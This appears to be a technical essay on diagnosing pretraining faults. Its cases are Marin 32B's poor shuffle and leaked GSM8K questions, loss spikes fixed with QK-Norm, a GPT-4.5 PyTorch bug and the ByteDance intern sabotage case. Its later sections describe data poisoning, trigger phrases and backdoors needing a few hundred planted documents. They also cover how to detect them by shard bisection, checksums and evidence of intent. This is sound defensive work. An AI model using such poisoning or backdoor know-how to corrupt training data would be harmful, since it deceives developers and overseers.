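The cooldown began at update 160,000 and lasted 32,000 updates. Near update 190,000, the training loss shifted to a new level and stayed there, while held-out loss remained steady. Marin normally saw such a shift only after changing the data mixture, but this time it hadn't changed anything. The team had already begun to wonder whether its shuffle was putting related text into the same batches.

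The training loss moved but the loss on a broad held-out set did not, so the text in the batches had probably become easier or harder to predict. If the model had suddenly become worse, the held-out loss should have risen too.

A developer can check the conclusion by running an older checkpoint on batches from before and after the shift. If the older model's loss changes by the same amount, the text caused the shift. Levanter's *Data Loader Design*, which documents Marin's training software, lists repeatable batches as a design goal, so a team could recreate the batches it needs. The check requires no training and would take minutes.

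Held-out loss can also change when the data is fine. In its earlier 8-billion-parameter run, Marin lengthened the periods in which it lowered the learning rate. Held-out loss then fell on several kinds of web text but rose on tweets, Reddit posts and 4chan. Unlike the training text, some of the held-out texts always ended with a space, and the model had become more confident that no space would follow.

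A small shift in training loss can be easy to measure if it lasts. If the loss on individual sequences has a standard deviation of 0.5 nats, as in the SmolLM3 example, the average over Marin's batches of 8,192 sequences has a standard deviation of about 0.0055 nats. The difference between the mean of 100 batches before a shift and the mean of 100 after it has a standard error of about 0.0008 nats, so a shift of 0.01 nats would be about 13 standard errors.

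An alarm designed for loss spikes could easily miss a small, permanent shift in loss. *K2-V2* (2025), a report on an openly developed language model, flags points with a standardised score above 5. With a standard deviation of 0.0055 nats, the loss would have to jump by about 0.028 nats to be flagged, so a permanent shift of 0.01 nats would rarely trigger the alarm.

Poison that first appears partway through a run could produce the same pattern as Marin's shuffle. If 1% of the tokens became gibberish, training loss would rise by about 0.095 nats, from 2.3 to 2.395. Experiments by Ru and colleagues suggest that held-out loss would rise much less, since 5% gibberish raised it by only about 0.006. An abrupt change in the data may therefore be much easier to see in training loss than in held-out loss, provided the mixture otherwise stays constant.

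### How a linear shuffle can leave text in order

Marin's software keeps the mixture constant. By default, each source supplies a fixed number of samples to every block of 2,048, according to Levanter's *Dataset Format Reference*. A shift therefore had to come from a change within one or more of the sources, not from a batch that happened to contain more code or fewer web pages. The shuffle determines the order in which the model reads each source.

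Marin used a linear shuffle. If a source has N items, the shuffle reads item p(x) at position x:

p(x) = (ax + b) mod N

The "mod N" means that the count starts again from 0 when it reaches N. The starting point is b, and a is the step from one item to the next. The step must share no factor with N other than 1, or the shuffle would miss some items. For example, with N = 20, a = 4 and b = 3, it would read items 3, 7, 11, 15 and 19 and then return to 3.

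A small example with 20 documents shows how much the step matters. News is stored in positions 0 to 9 and recipes in positions 10 to 19. The program reads the documents in batches of four, with b = 3.

| Step a | Start of the reading order | Recipes in each of the five batches |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 | 0, 1, 4, 4, 1 |
| 7 | 3, 10, 17, 4, 11, 18 | 2, 3, 2, 1, 2 |
| 19 | 3, 2, 1, 0, 19, 18 | 0, 4, 4, 2, 0 |

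All three steps read every document exactly once. A step of 7 mixes the two kinds of text fairly well, but a step of 1 reads the documents in their stored order, and a step of 19 reads them backwards. According to Marin, the method's weakness is that training goes through distinct phases when the step is very small or very large and the data isn't already shuffled.

A step that seems large can still be too small for a large source. For example, if a source has a billion sequences and supplies 1,000 to each batch, a step of 101 means that each batch draws from a stretch of 101,000 neighbouring sequences, or about 0.01% of the source. The program then needs about 9,900 updates to pass through the source once. If the last 5% of the source is harder to predict than the rest, the training loss rises after about 9,400 updates and stays high for about 500. If the loss shifts near the end of a run,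 it may not have time to shift back.

Steps in the middle of the range can also fail. With the same billion sequences and a step of 500,000,001, the program reads sequences 0, 500,000,001, 2, 500,000,003 and so on. It alternates between two places half the source apart, so each batch consists of two groups of close neighbours.

Stored text often has some order. Levanter's design document describes a program that takes documents from each shard in turn and drops a shard when it runs out. The end of the stored text therefore comes only from the shards with the most documents. If those shards come from an unusual set of websites, the model trains on a different kind of text when it reaches the end. This could explain Marin's shift. The team identified the shuffling method as the problem but did not trace the shift to particular documents.

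### The Feistel shuffle

The simplest alternative is to store a complete random order, but for a billion items the table takes about 4 gigabytes. Marin preferred to calculate each position when needed, which also lets a run resume at any point. For the second attempt, it switched to a Feistel shuffle, which is named after a design used in encryption and also calculates positions when needed.

A Feistel shuffle writes an item's number in binary and splits the digits into a left half L and a right half R. It then carries out several rounds of

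new L = R

new R = L XOR F(R, key)

XOR compares two binary digits and gives 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. F is a function that scrambles its input, and each round has its own key. The step is always reversible because the new left half still contains R, so the program can recalculate F and recover L. No two items can therefore end up in the same position.

One round shows the difference from a constant step. With 16 items, each half of the index has two binary digits. If F turns 10 into 11, 11 into 00 and 00 into 01, the round moves item 6 (01 10) to position 10 (10 10), item 7 (01 11) to position 13 (11 01) and item 8 (10 00) to position 3 (00 11). Further rounds scatter these neighbours more thoroughly.

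A Feistel shuffle also has many more possible settings than a linear one. *Bandwidth-Optimal Random Shuffling for GPUs* (2021), which covers both methods, gives the Feistel key length as log₂(n) × k bits for n items and k rounds. For a billion items and six rounds, the key is about 180 bits long, which allows about 2^180 keys. The linear shuffle has fewer than 2^60 combinations of a and b, and many of them keep neighbouring items together.

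Levanter's documentation still lists the linear shuffle as the default, with a note that this will change because the Feistel shuffle is better. Another team that keeps the default could have the same fault.

Poor shuffling also makes each update less reliable. If B sequences have losses with variance σ² and every pair has a correlation of ρ, the variance of the batch average is

(σ² / B) × (1 + (B − 1) × ρ)

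With Marin's 8,192 sequences per batch, a correlation of 0.001 makes the variance about nine times as large, so the noise triples. The same formula applies to each component of the gradient, so related text in a batch also makes the direction of each update noisier.

In small runs, a single long document can cause this problem. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*, an account of a contest to train a small model quickly, notes that one web document of up to 70,000 tokens could supply a quarter of an update's 262,144 tokens. The contestants used only the first 2,048 tokens of each document, so every update included text from at least 128 documents.

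Arcee had a similar concern during the training of its Trinity Large model. According to the *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026), the software processed documents as it read them and might have left long ones in consecutive batches for too long. Arcee added a buffer partway through the run, from which the software drew documents at random. It also introduced a measure called BatchHet, which divides a batch into small parts and compares their losses:

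BatchHet = highest loss in any part − average loss of all parts

A high value suggests that similar text has collected in one part of the batch. The measure could also reveal a block of gibberish that doesn't show up in the batch average, but thorough shuffling would spread the gibberish out and lower the value.

### Leaked test questions that lowered a score

The same cooldown had a second fault. Marin had taken its mathematics data from Dolmino, a collection published by AI2, and one file in it contained test questions from GSM8K. The team had already corrected its processing code to exclude that file, but the cooldown used a copy of the data that had been stored on the cluster before the correction.

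The leak seems to have made Marin 32B look much worse on GSM8K, although in controlled experiments leaked questions usually make a model look better. With the standard prompts of LM Eval Harness, a widely used testing program, Marin 32B scored 54.7. OLMo 2 32B, the weakest of the models that Marin compared it with, scored 76.4. Marin 32B did much better with the prompt format used by AI2, and this difference led the team to investigate.

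The original GSM8K solutions contain notes for a calculator, which repeat a calculation inside angle brackets before the result. The leaked copy used AI2's format, which leaves these notes out. According to Marin, training on the leaked copy led the model to assign the notes very low probability. The standard prompts include them, so the model did badly on questions it could answer in AI2's format.

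A change in just a few tokens can have a large effect on the loss. If the model's probability for the opening bracket falls from 0.2 to 0.0002, the loss on that token rises by ln 1,000, or 6.9 nats. A worked solution may contain several of these bracketed notes, and a prompt usually contains several solutions.

Checking only for suspiciously high scores would have missed this leak. Testing the same questions in two formats is more useful, because a model that has learned to solve the problems should do reasonably well in both. But a large gap doesn't prove there was a leak, since some models are sensitive to the format.

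Contamination probably doesn't explain all of the shortfall. The model also scored only 10.4 on MATH, which the team had no reason to think had leaked. After the second cooldown, which excluded the leaked file, the model scored 69.1 on GSM8K, still 7 points below OLMo 2 32B. The mathematics data in the first cooldown may have been too scarce or too weak.

Reading the corrected code would not have revealed the leak, because the new version excludes the test file but the training run continued to use data made by the old version. To find the leak, the team would have had to search the stored files for GSM8K questions, or rebuild the files and compare checksums. Marin has since added checks for this kind of error.

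### What the second cooldown changed

Marin discarded the first cooldown and returned to the checkpoint from update 160,000. It then ran another 32,000 updates with the same learning rate schedule, the Feistel shuffle and new mathematics data. The discarded run had used 1.074 trillion tokens, a sixth of the 6.437 trillion used to train the finished model. The discarded run also took about 2 × 10^23 operations, twice the compute used to train the largest Delphi model.

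The shift in training loss didn't return, and all held-out losses were lower, not only those on code. The first cooldown's smooth held-out curve had shown no sudden damage, but it hadn't shown that the run was healthy. Nobody could see that the loss was higher than it needed to be until Marin had a second run to compare it with. SmolLM3's team likewise needed the older SmolLM2 for comparison.

The improvement can't be credited to the shuffle alone, because the mixture also changed. About 70% of the mixture, mostly web text, had the same shares in both cooldowns. Within the other 30%, Marin replaced the Dolmino mathematics data, which made up 1.1% of the first mixture, with MegaMath sources, which made up 12.3% of the second. The shares of scientific papers and several other sources fell by more than a third to make room. Around update 174,000, the team also added a collection of filtered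 Python code.

Benchmark scores rose most where the new data would be expected to help, as the scores published by Marin show.

| Benchmark | First cooldown | Second cooldown |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 54.7 | 69.1 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 29.3 | 42.7 |
| MATH | 10.4 | 15.3 |
| MMLU | 72.9 | 74.7 |
| HellaSwag | 86.6 | 86.9 |
| ARC Challenge | 65.8 | 65.7 |
| Average of 19 benchmarks | 63.0 | 65.2 |

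GSM8K, HumanEval and MATH account for about three quarters of the rise in the average. Six of the 19 scores fell, most by 0.2 points or less. The better shuffle may have contributed to the gains, but more mathematics and Python in the training data could explain most of them.

Held-out loss on ordinary web text is better evidence for the shuffle, because the web sources kept the same shares, though the new data could have had some effect there too. Two short runs from the same checkpoint, with the first mixture and different shuffles, would separate the two causes. At 50 billion tokens each, they would use less than a tenth of the tokens in one full cooldown. They might not reveal the fault, because the shift became visible only after about a trillion tokens.

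The shift in training loss when the fault disappeared has the same complication. A change in the discarded mathematics data could have caused it, but that data made up only 1.1% of the mixture, so its loss would have had to change by almost a full nat to move the average by 0.01. The shuffle is the more plausible cause.

Marin replaced the linear shuffle only for the second cooldown, so the final model still includes 160,000 updates, or about 5.4 trillion tokens, from before the change. It is unknown whether the linear shuffle did lasting harm in that part of the run, because there is no comparable run with a better shuffle.

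### Loss spikes cured by a change of architecture

Earlier in the same run, Marin had a different problem that it couldn't solve by changing the data. Marin 32B's training loss spiked much more often than the 8-billion-parameter model's, though at first it recovered quickly each time. The team noticed that unusually large updates came before large gradients, which came before the spikes.

It therefore tried to limit the updates. At update 56,400 it lowered the maximum size of the gradient from 1.0 to 0.2, close to the gradient's typical size. At about 72,200 it began to cap any update more than two standard deviations above the recent average and made the software skip the worst ones. These measures may have made the spikes milder but didn't stop them.

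Around update 80,000, the loss spiked and didn't return to its previous level, which Marin called the "Bad Spike". The team tried skipping the update that seemed responsible, rebuilding the optimizer's records of earlier updates, and switching to the Muon optimizer. Each attempt failed or helped only for a while.

The cure was QK-Norm, a change to attention, the part of the model that decides how much each token should draw on earlier ones. Attention multiplies a query vector q by a key vector k to get a score. If the vectors grow during training, the scores can become extreme and a small change in the weights can have a large effect. QK-Norm rescales both vectors first. In simplified form, the score becomes

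score = s × (q / ‖q‖) · (k / ‖k‖)

where s is a scaling factor. The lengths of q and k no longer affect the result.

Marin added QK-Norm to the checkpoint from update 80,000 and continued training on the same data mixture. The loss was higher at first but recovered after about 6.5 billion tokens according to the team's early account, or 10 billion according to its later one. The loss did not spike again in the remaining 2.7 trillion tokens before the cooldown. Since the mixture had stayed the same, this is good evidence that the model's design caused the instability.

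In both the Bad Spike and the later shuffling fault, the training loss settled at a new level. Smaller updates or a new architecture would not have fixed the cause of the shuffling fault. Marin suspected the data because the held-out loss stayed steady.

Skipping a batch after a loss spike is a weak test of whether the batch's text was bad. In *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes* (2026), removing the batches that triggered spikes and restoring the optimizer's earlier state only postponed the next spikes. Ignoring the highest-loss tokens, as few as 0.2% of the total, suppressed the visible spikes but made the model learn less well. Adding trainable scaling factors to the normalisation layers greatly reduced the spikes in five pairs of runs with matching seeds.

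Bad text can still contribute to loss spikes. While developing OLMo 2, AI2 found that documents with long repeated sequences can cause them, and *2 OLMo 2 Furious* describes a filter that removes such documents. An unstable model may spike on text that a stable one would learn from without trouble, so a team that fixes the architecture should still inspect the batches that came just before the spikes.

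## How long damage went unnoticed, and telling sabotage from accident

Marin had trained on more than six trillion tokens with a poor shuffle before the training loss shifted, and Hugging Face trained SmolLM3 on one trillion before it noticed the seed fault. The table compares these with four other faults from the Marin 32B, SmolLM3 and BloombergGPT runs. All six appear to have been accidents. Some had nothing to do with the data, but they show roughly how long a team can train before it notices a problem.

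| Fault | First signal | Training before anyone noticed | Time to a diagnosis | Work lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3: sequences of each document read in order | Noisier training loss | Little | Short, because the team remembered a similar bug | About an hour of reshuffling and a relaunch |
| SmolLM3: shared random seed | Benchmark scores below a smaller model's | 1 trillion tokens, or about two days | Less than a day | 1 trillion tokens |
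| BloombergGPT: documents sorted by date (suspected) | Flat held-out loss | About a week | Never settled | About a week of training |
| Marin 32B: unstable attention | Spikes in training loss | Little, but the spikes seemed harmless | About 800 billion tokens from the first countermeasure to the cure | About 20 billion tokens of test runs |
| Marin 32B: poor shuffle | Lasting shift in training loss | 6.4 trillion tokens, the last trillion in the cooldown | No date published, but the team already suspected the shuffle | The cooldown of 1.07 trillion tokens |
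| Marin 32B: leaked GSM8K questions | Low score with one prompt format | Up to 1.07 trillion tokens | No date published | The same cooldown |

Teams found four of the six faults from the loss curve, which became noisier, flattened, spiked or moved to a new level. A team can see such a change without knowing what the loss should be. The other two, the seed fault and the leaked questions, left the curve looking normal, and teams found them because a benchmark score didn't fit with another result.

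Bad data that arrives partway through a run may therefore show up in the loss, while detecting bad data present from the first step probably requires an outside reference. Either way, the warning can come too late to prevent the damage. A source of 50 billion tokens that makes up 5% of the mixture lasts for a trillion tokens of training, so a team that notices a fault at that point may already have trained on the whole source.

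The table includes only faults that someone noticed and published. Suppose ten runs have a fault, five teams notice it after a trillion tokens and five never do. The published cases would have an average delay of a trillion tokens and would not show that half the faults went unnoticed. Damage by an attacker who tries to stay hidden is especially likely to be missing. The three teams were also unusually frank about their mistakes, and companies that keep theirs private may take more or less time to notice them.

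### The GPT-4.5 bug that looked like several

While training GPT-4.5, OpenAI found a bug in torch.sum, a function that adds up numbers in PyTorch, a widely used library for training neural networks. OpenAI staff described the search for the bug in the recorded discussion of April 2025. According to TIMEWELL, a company that published an account of the discussion, the function accessed the wrong part of memory, but only with certain distributions of data and on a rarely used code path.

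The team first suspected its own, more complicated code, which was reasonable because much of the set-up was new. *GPT 4.5* quotes Amin Tootoonchian, OpenAI's chief system architect, as saying that the company couldn't have trained the model on exactly the same software as GPT-4 and needed more computing power than one cluster could supply. A hardware fault was also plausible, since OpenAI's systems were large enough to produce kinds of failure that the manufacturers had never seen. The last explanation on the team's list was a fault in a basic function that programmers everywhere use.

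The bug caused several distinct symptoms, probably because of how it affected memory. If a program reads from an address it isn't allowed to use, it crashes. If the address is allowed but wrong, the program reads an unrelated number and continues with an incorrect sum. Depending on what the sum was for, the result might be a strange gradient, a jump in the loss or nothing visible. An engineer investigating crashes has little reason to connect them with a colleague's strange gradients.

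Weights & Biases' *OpenAI opens up about Pre-training GPT-4.5* describes silent errors that took extensive debugging to isolate. According to ZenML's *Training and deploying GPT-4.5*, the bug appeared rarely but consistently throughout the run. Rare faults are also slow to rule out. If a fault strikes each update with probability p, the chance of seeing n normal updates in a row while the fault is still there is

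(1 − p)^n ≈ e^(−pn)

To bring this chance below 5%, n has to be about 3/p. If a fault occurs once in 10,000 updates, a team would need to see about 30,000 updates without the fault to be fairly sure that a fix had worked.

A bug like this is easy to mistake for bad data. Because certain data triggers it, the same batch fails again on any machine. The failure disappears when the team removes that batch, but returns when another batch happens to have similar numbers.

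### The ByteDance intern

The best-known case of alleged sabotage inside an AI company happened at ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok. In its first public statement, reported in the BBC's *TikTok owner sacks intern for sabotaging AI project*, ByteDance confirmed that it had dismissed an intern in August 2024 for "maliciously interfering" with the training of an AI model. It denied rumours that the interference had disrupted thousands of processors and cost more than $10 million, and said its large language models were unaffected.

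虎嗅网's *田柯宇发誓，说谎会“终生研究受挫* (2026), a commentary on a Chinese business site, quotes an internal ByteDance notice of November 2024. According to the notice, the intern was unhappy with how the team shared out resources, and in June and July 2024 he wrote and altered code to attack a research project's training runs. ByteDance then sued him for 8 million yuan, about $1.1 million. TechNode's *ByteDance sues former intern for alleged code tampering* (2024) reports the company's position that he interfered with a research project but did not affect any official ones. Insurance Journal (2024) described the target as infrastructure for training large language models, which doesn't fit the company's statement.

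The court ordered the intern to pay ByteDance 500,000 yuan for breach of contract and to forfeit his wages, according to a ruling seen by Bloomberg and cited in 凤凰网's *被字节辞退实习生AI创业融资近3000万美元，叫板“AI教母”？* (2026), a report on a Chinese news site. It rejected ByteDance's 8 million yuan claim and its demand for a public apology, according to 凤凰网's *被字节开除实习生田柯宇创业估值2亿美元 投毒事件双方说法分歧* (2026). ByteDance appealed, and the appeal was still undecided in October 2026.

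In a podcast that month, the intern admitted using a script to stop or freeze another intern's programs about five times over roughly ten days. He said he did it because that intern had been shutting down other people's work. He denied wanting the computing power for himself or touching anyone else's experiments.

Former colleagues dispute this in a written statement. 凤凰网 says three named witnesses support the statement, while 虎嗅网 says five do. It alleges that over four to five months the intern interfered with an image-generation project and then a video-generation project, by changing shared software in ways that made the failures look random. 凤凰网 confirmed from public profiles that some of the witnesses had worked on the video project, which makes the statement more credible but doesn't prove its claims. Neither ByteDance nor the intern had responded to the new allegations when the article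 appeared.

虎嗅网 notes that Meta recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or nearly eight a day, while training Llama 3 on 16,384 processors. With that many ordinary failures, a few extra ones caused by sabotage would not stand out. The colleagues say they worked in shifts around the clock and began to doubt their technical judgement. Even when training recovered after a change, they couldn't be sure they had fixed anything.

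By their account, the search ended by chance on 30 July 2024, when someone looking into a failed run noticed altered code on one machine. Its login records showed only its owner and the intern, and the next day a colleague found scripts in the intern's personal directory that appeared to be for disrupting training. If the statement is accurate, the team took months to notice the sabotage and then about a day to connect it to a person.

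### From a symptom to a cause

A strange loss curve or a disappointing score can come from the hardware, the code, the order of the data or its content. Before testing these explanations, a developer should copy the checkpoints, logs and data files to separate storage and record their checksums, because repairs tend to overwrite the evidence.

Hardware is often the easiest cause to exclude. The developer loads the last good checkpoint and trains on the same batches again, using different machines. If the fault doesn't return, the original machines were probably responsible, unless the fault is too rare to appear in a short replay. If it returns at the same batch, hardware is very unlikely to be the cause. Two normal replays may differ slightly because processors can add numbers in a different order, so the developer has to know how large that difference usually is.

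Hugging Face used similar reasoning when SmolLM3's training kept slowing down. Compared with earlier tests, the dataset was larger, the planned run was longer, and the hardware was under sustained load. Moving the data from shared storage to each machine's own drives fixed the largest slowdown, but sharp drops in speed remained. The team could reproduce them on any single machine, which ruled out a hardware failure. When the team cut the planned number of updates to a hundredth, the drops became smaller. The cause was the dataloader, which built an index that grew with the length of the run.

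Replaying a batch on the same software can't rule out a bug in the code, so the developer runs the same batch through an independent implementation of the model, as in Amazon's checks. If the results agree, a bug in the training code is unlikely unless both versions share it. If only one version fails, the batch may be good text that triggers a bug, as in the GPT-4.5 run.

Next, the developer compares training loss with held-out loss. If only training loss moves, as in Marin 32B's cooldown, the batches have probably changed. A failure in the weights or the optimizer is then unlikely, but either the order or the content of the data could be the cause. If both losses rise, something has damaged the model, and the cause could be data or code. If both look normal and only a benchmark score is low, the fault may have been there from the start, or the held-out text may not cover the affected ability.

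Breaking the training loss down by source narrows the search further. A rise in every source at once suggests a shared cause, such as the learning rate or the processing software, while a rise in one source suggests a problem with that source's text or the order in which the model reads it. To test the order, the developer can go back to the checkpoint and train on the same documents in a new random order. If the held-out loss is clearly lower, the old order was harmful, but if it is just as high, the order is probably not the cause. The shape of the training curve is a poor guide here, because shuffling turns a short burst of bad text into a long, slight rise in loss.

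The developer can then test the content with two annealing runs, one with the suspect shards and one with an equal amount of trusted text from the same sources. Both runs use the same code, similar hardware and the same shuffling method, so a difference larger than seed noise must come from the text.

### Halving a set of 64 shards

Suppose the suspect data consists of 64 shards of equal size, and a bug has turned all the text in one of them into gibberish. The developer randomly splits the shards into two halves, trains a small model on each, and repeats the process on the half that gives the higher held-out loss. Six rounds narrow the 64 shards to one and take 12 training runs, compared with 64 for testing every shard separately.

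The search also gets easier each round. Each model trains only on its own half, so the bad shard makes up 1/32 of the data in the first round, 1/16 in the second and all of it in the last. The table uses the invented linear law from earlier, in which perplexity rises by 1% for each 1% of poison, and seed noise of 0.0082 nats per run. It also includes a harder case in which only 1% of the bad shard is gibberish. The law is least realistic at the high poison rates in the later rounds.

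| Round | Shards in each half | Gap in loss if the whole shard is bad (nats) | Gap if 1% of it is bad (nats) | Chance of keeping the right half if 1% is bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32 | 0.031 | 0.0003 | 51% |
| 2 | 16 | 0.061 | 0.0006 | 52% |
| 3 | 8 | 0.118 | 0.0012 | 54% |
| 4 | 4 | 0.223 | 0.0025 | 59% |
| 5 | 2 | 0.405 | 0.0050 | 67% |
| 6 | 1 | 0.693 | 0.0100 | 81% |

If the whole shard is bad, the developer keeps the half containing it about 99.6% of the time in the first round and almost always after that. If only 1% of the shard is bad, the developer chooses correctly in all six rounds less than 5% of the time, compared with 1.6% for a blind guess among the 64 shards. Training a separate model on each shard and picking the shard with the worst model would succeed about 15% of the time.

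The method can also fail when there are two bad shards. They have a 51% chance of landing in different halves in the first round, which would damage both models equally. The developer would see no gap between the models and might conclude that the data was fine. A third model trained on trusted text would show that both halves were bad, and the developer could then search each half separately.

For lightly corrupted shards, the better first step is to run a saved checkpoint over all 64 shards, without any training, and record the loss on each sequence. If 1% of a shard is gibberish, the shard's average loss rises nearly ten times as much as held-out loss does after training on that shard alone. Shards also differ in difficulty for innocent reasons, but individual sequences of pure gibberish stand out. Fluent false statements would not stand out this way.

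After finding a bad shard, the developer's last step is to trace the damage to its origin by running the recorded version of the processing code on the original text and comparing the checksum of the result with that of the stored file. If they match, the damage came from the original text or the processing code, and reading the original shows which. If they don't match, something changed the file after processing, such as a failing disk, an interrupted copy, a script or a person. The comparison works only if the processing gives the same output every time and the developer kept a copy of the original text, since web pages change.

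### Evidence of intent

No loss measurement, however precise, can distinguish sabotage from an accident that produces the same data, because they differ only in how the files were created. If a bug garbled one shard and an employee trying to harm the model produced an identical one, a model trained on either would have the same losses in every domain and on every token, apart from seed noise.

Bayes' rule gives a way to weigh other evidence:

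odds of sabotage after the evidence = odds before × P(evidence if sabotage) / P(evidence if accident)

Suppose 1% of faults are sabotage and the rest are accidents. A rise of 0.02 nats in held-out loss is about equally likely in either case, so it doesn't change the probability of sabotage. The developer then learns that someone edited the file by hand after processing. If this happens in 50% of sabotage cases and 2% of accidents, the probability rises to about 20%. The developer also finds the same odd phrase in front of false statements in hundreds of unrelated documents. If that happens in 50% of sabotage cases and 0.1% of accidents, the probability exceeds 99%. These numbers are invented, and the calculation assumes that the two findings are independent once the cause is known.

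Provenance records show what should have happened to a file: where the text came from, which version of the code processed it and who started the job. They can also clear people of suspicion. Marin traced the leaked test questions in Marin 32B's data to an outdated stored copy, which fits a mistake much better than an attempt to cheat.

Checksums, also called file hashes, are better evidence of a change than the date on a file, which anyone with enough access can reset. But a matching checksum doesn't mean the file is clean, since text poisoned on the web before the download will still match. The recorded checksums also have to be stored where people who can edit the data can't change them.

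Access logs can narrow down who changed a file, but they don't prove who was using the account, and people have innocent reasons to log in. According to 虎嗅网, when the team leader asked the ByteDance intern why he had logged in to the machine, he said he wanted to study the code. The scripts that colleagues say they found the next day are stronger evidence than the login, because they are harder to explain innocently.

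If an outsider planted the poisoned text on public web pages, the developer's logs and checksums will look normal. The evidence then has to come from the text and its history, such as a rare trigger phrase, a false claim repeated across unrelated sites, or a group of pages that appeared in the same week. Accidental damage tends to follow technical boundaries and might affect every file from one version of a program, or every document above a certain length, whatever the subject.

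Neither pattern is conclusive. Advertisers fill the web with repeated phrases and false claims meant for human readers or search engines, so text can be deliberate without being an attack on a model. An attacker can also make the damage look like a bug, as the ByteDance colleagues allege, so a lack of visible design is only weak evidence of an accident.

### When a developer needs to know

Much of the repair is the same whether the damage was sabotage or an accident. The developer removes the bad shards, returns to a checkpoint from before they arrived, and continues with clean text. Marin and Hugging Face could repair their runs without investigating motives. Investigating colleagues takes time and damages trust, and most suspicions of sabotage would be wrong if accidents are as common as the published cases suggest.

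The cause of the damage determines how much data the developer has to check. A bug in one version of a program affects the files that version produced, so the developer can list and rebuild them. But a person can choose what to damage, and someone who planted gibberish in one shard might also have planted the few hundred documents needed for a backdoor, which held-out loss would miss. If the developer suspects a person, they need to check every file that person could edit, and a checkpoint that looks healthy may not be safe to return to.

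Whether the damage was deliberate also affects whether the repair will last. The ByteDance colleagues say that the image-generation project first had trouble because it relied on a damaged copy of a public model. Downloading a fresh copy solved the problem, and nobody suspected sabotage. If their account is right, the person responsible still had access and moved on to the video project. Comparing the damaged copy's checksum with the public version's would have shown that the file had changed, but not who or what changed it, or why.

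An insider who sabotages training may also take part in diagnosing the damage. The colleagues allege that the intern attended the debugging meetings and adjusted his code in response to what he heard. A team can guard against this without having proof or accusing anyone. It can limit who is allowed to edit the training files, keep logs where the people under investigation can't change them, and have a small group repeat the important tests separately. These precautions take little effort compared with months of failed training.

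Dismissals and court cases require findings about what a person did and, often, why. 每日经济新闻's *北京首例破坏AI模型刑案落槌* (2026) reports Beijing's first criminal case over damage to an AI model, in which an engineer was sentenced to five years and ten months and had to pay about 204,000 yuan in compensation. According to 华龙网's *员工为干私活腾空间用代码17小时删光公司89TB数据，被判赔20.4万元* (2026), the engineer had deleted 89 terabytes of company data in 17 hours to make room for private work. The deletion was deliberate, but measuring a model's loss could not have revealed the reported motive.
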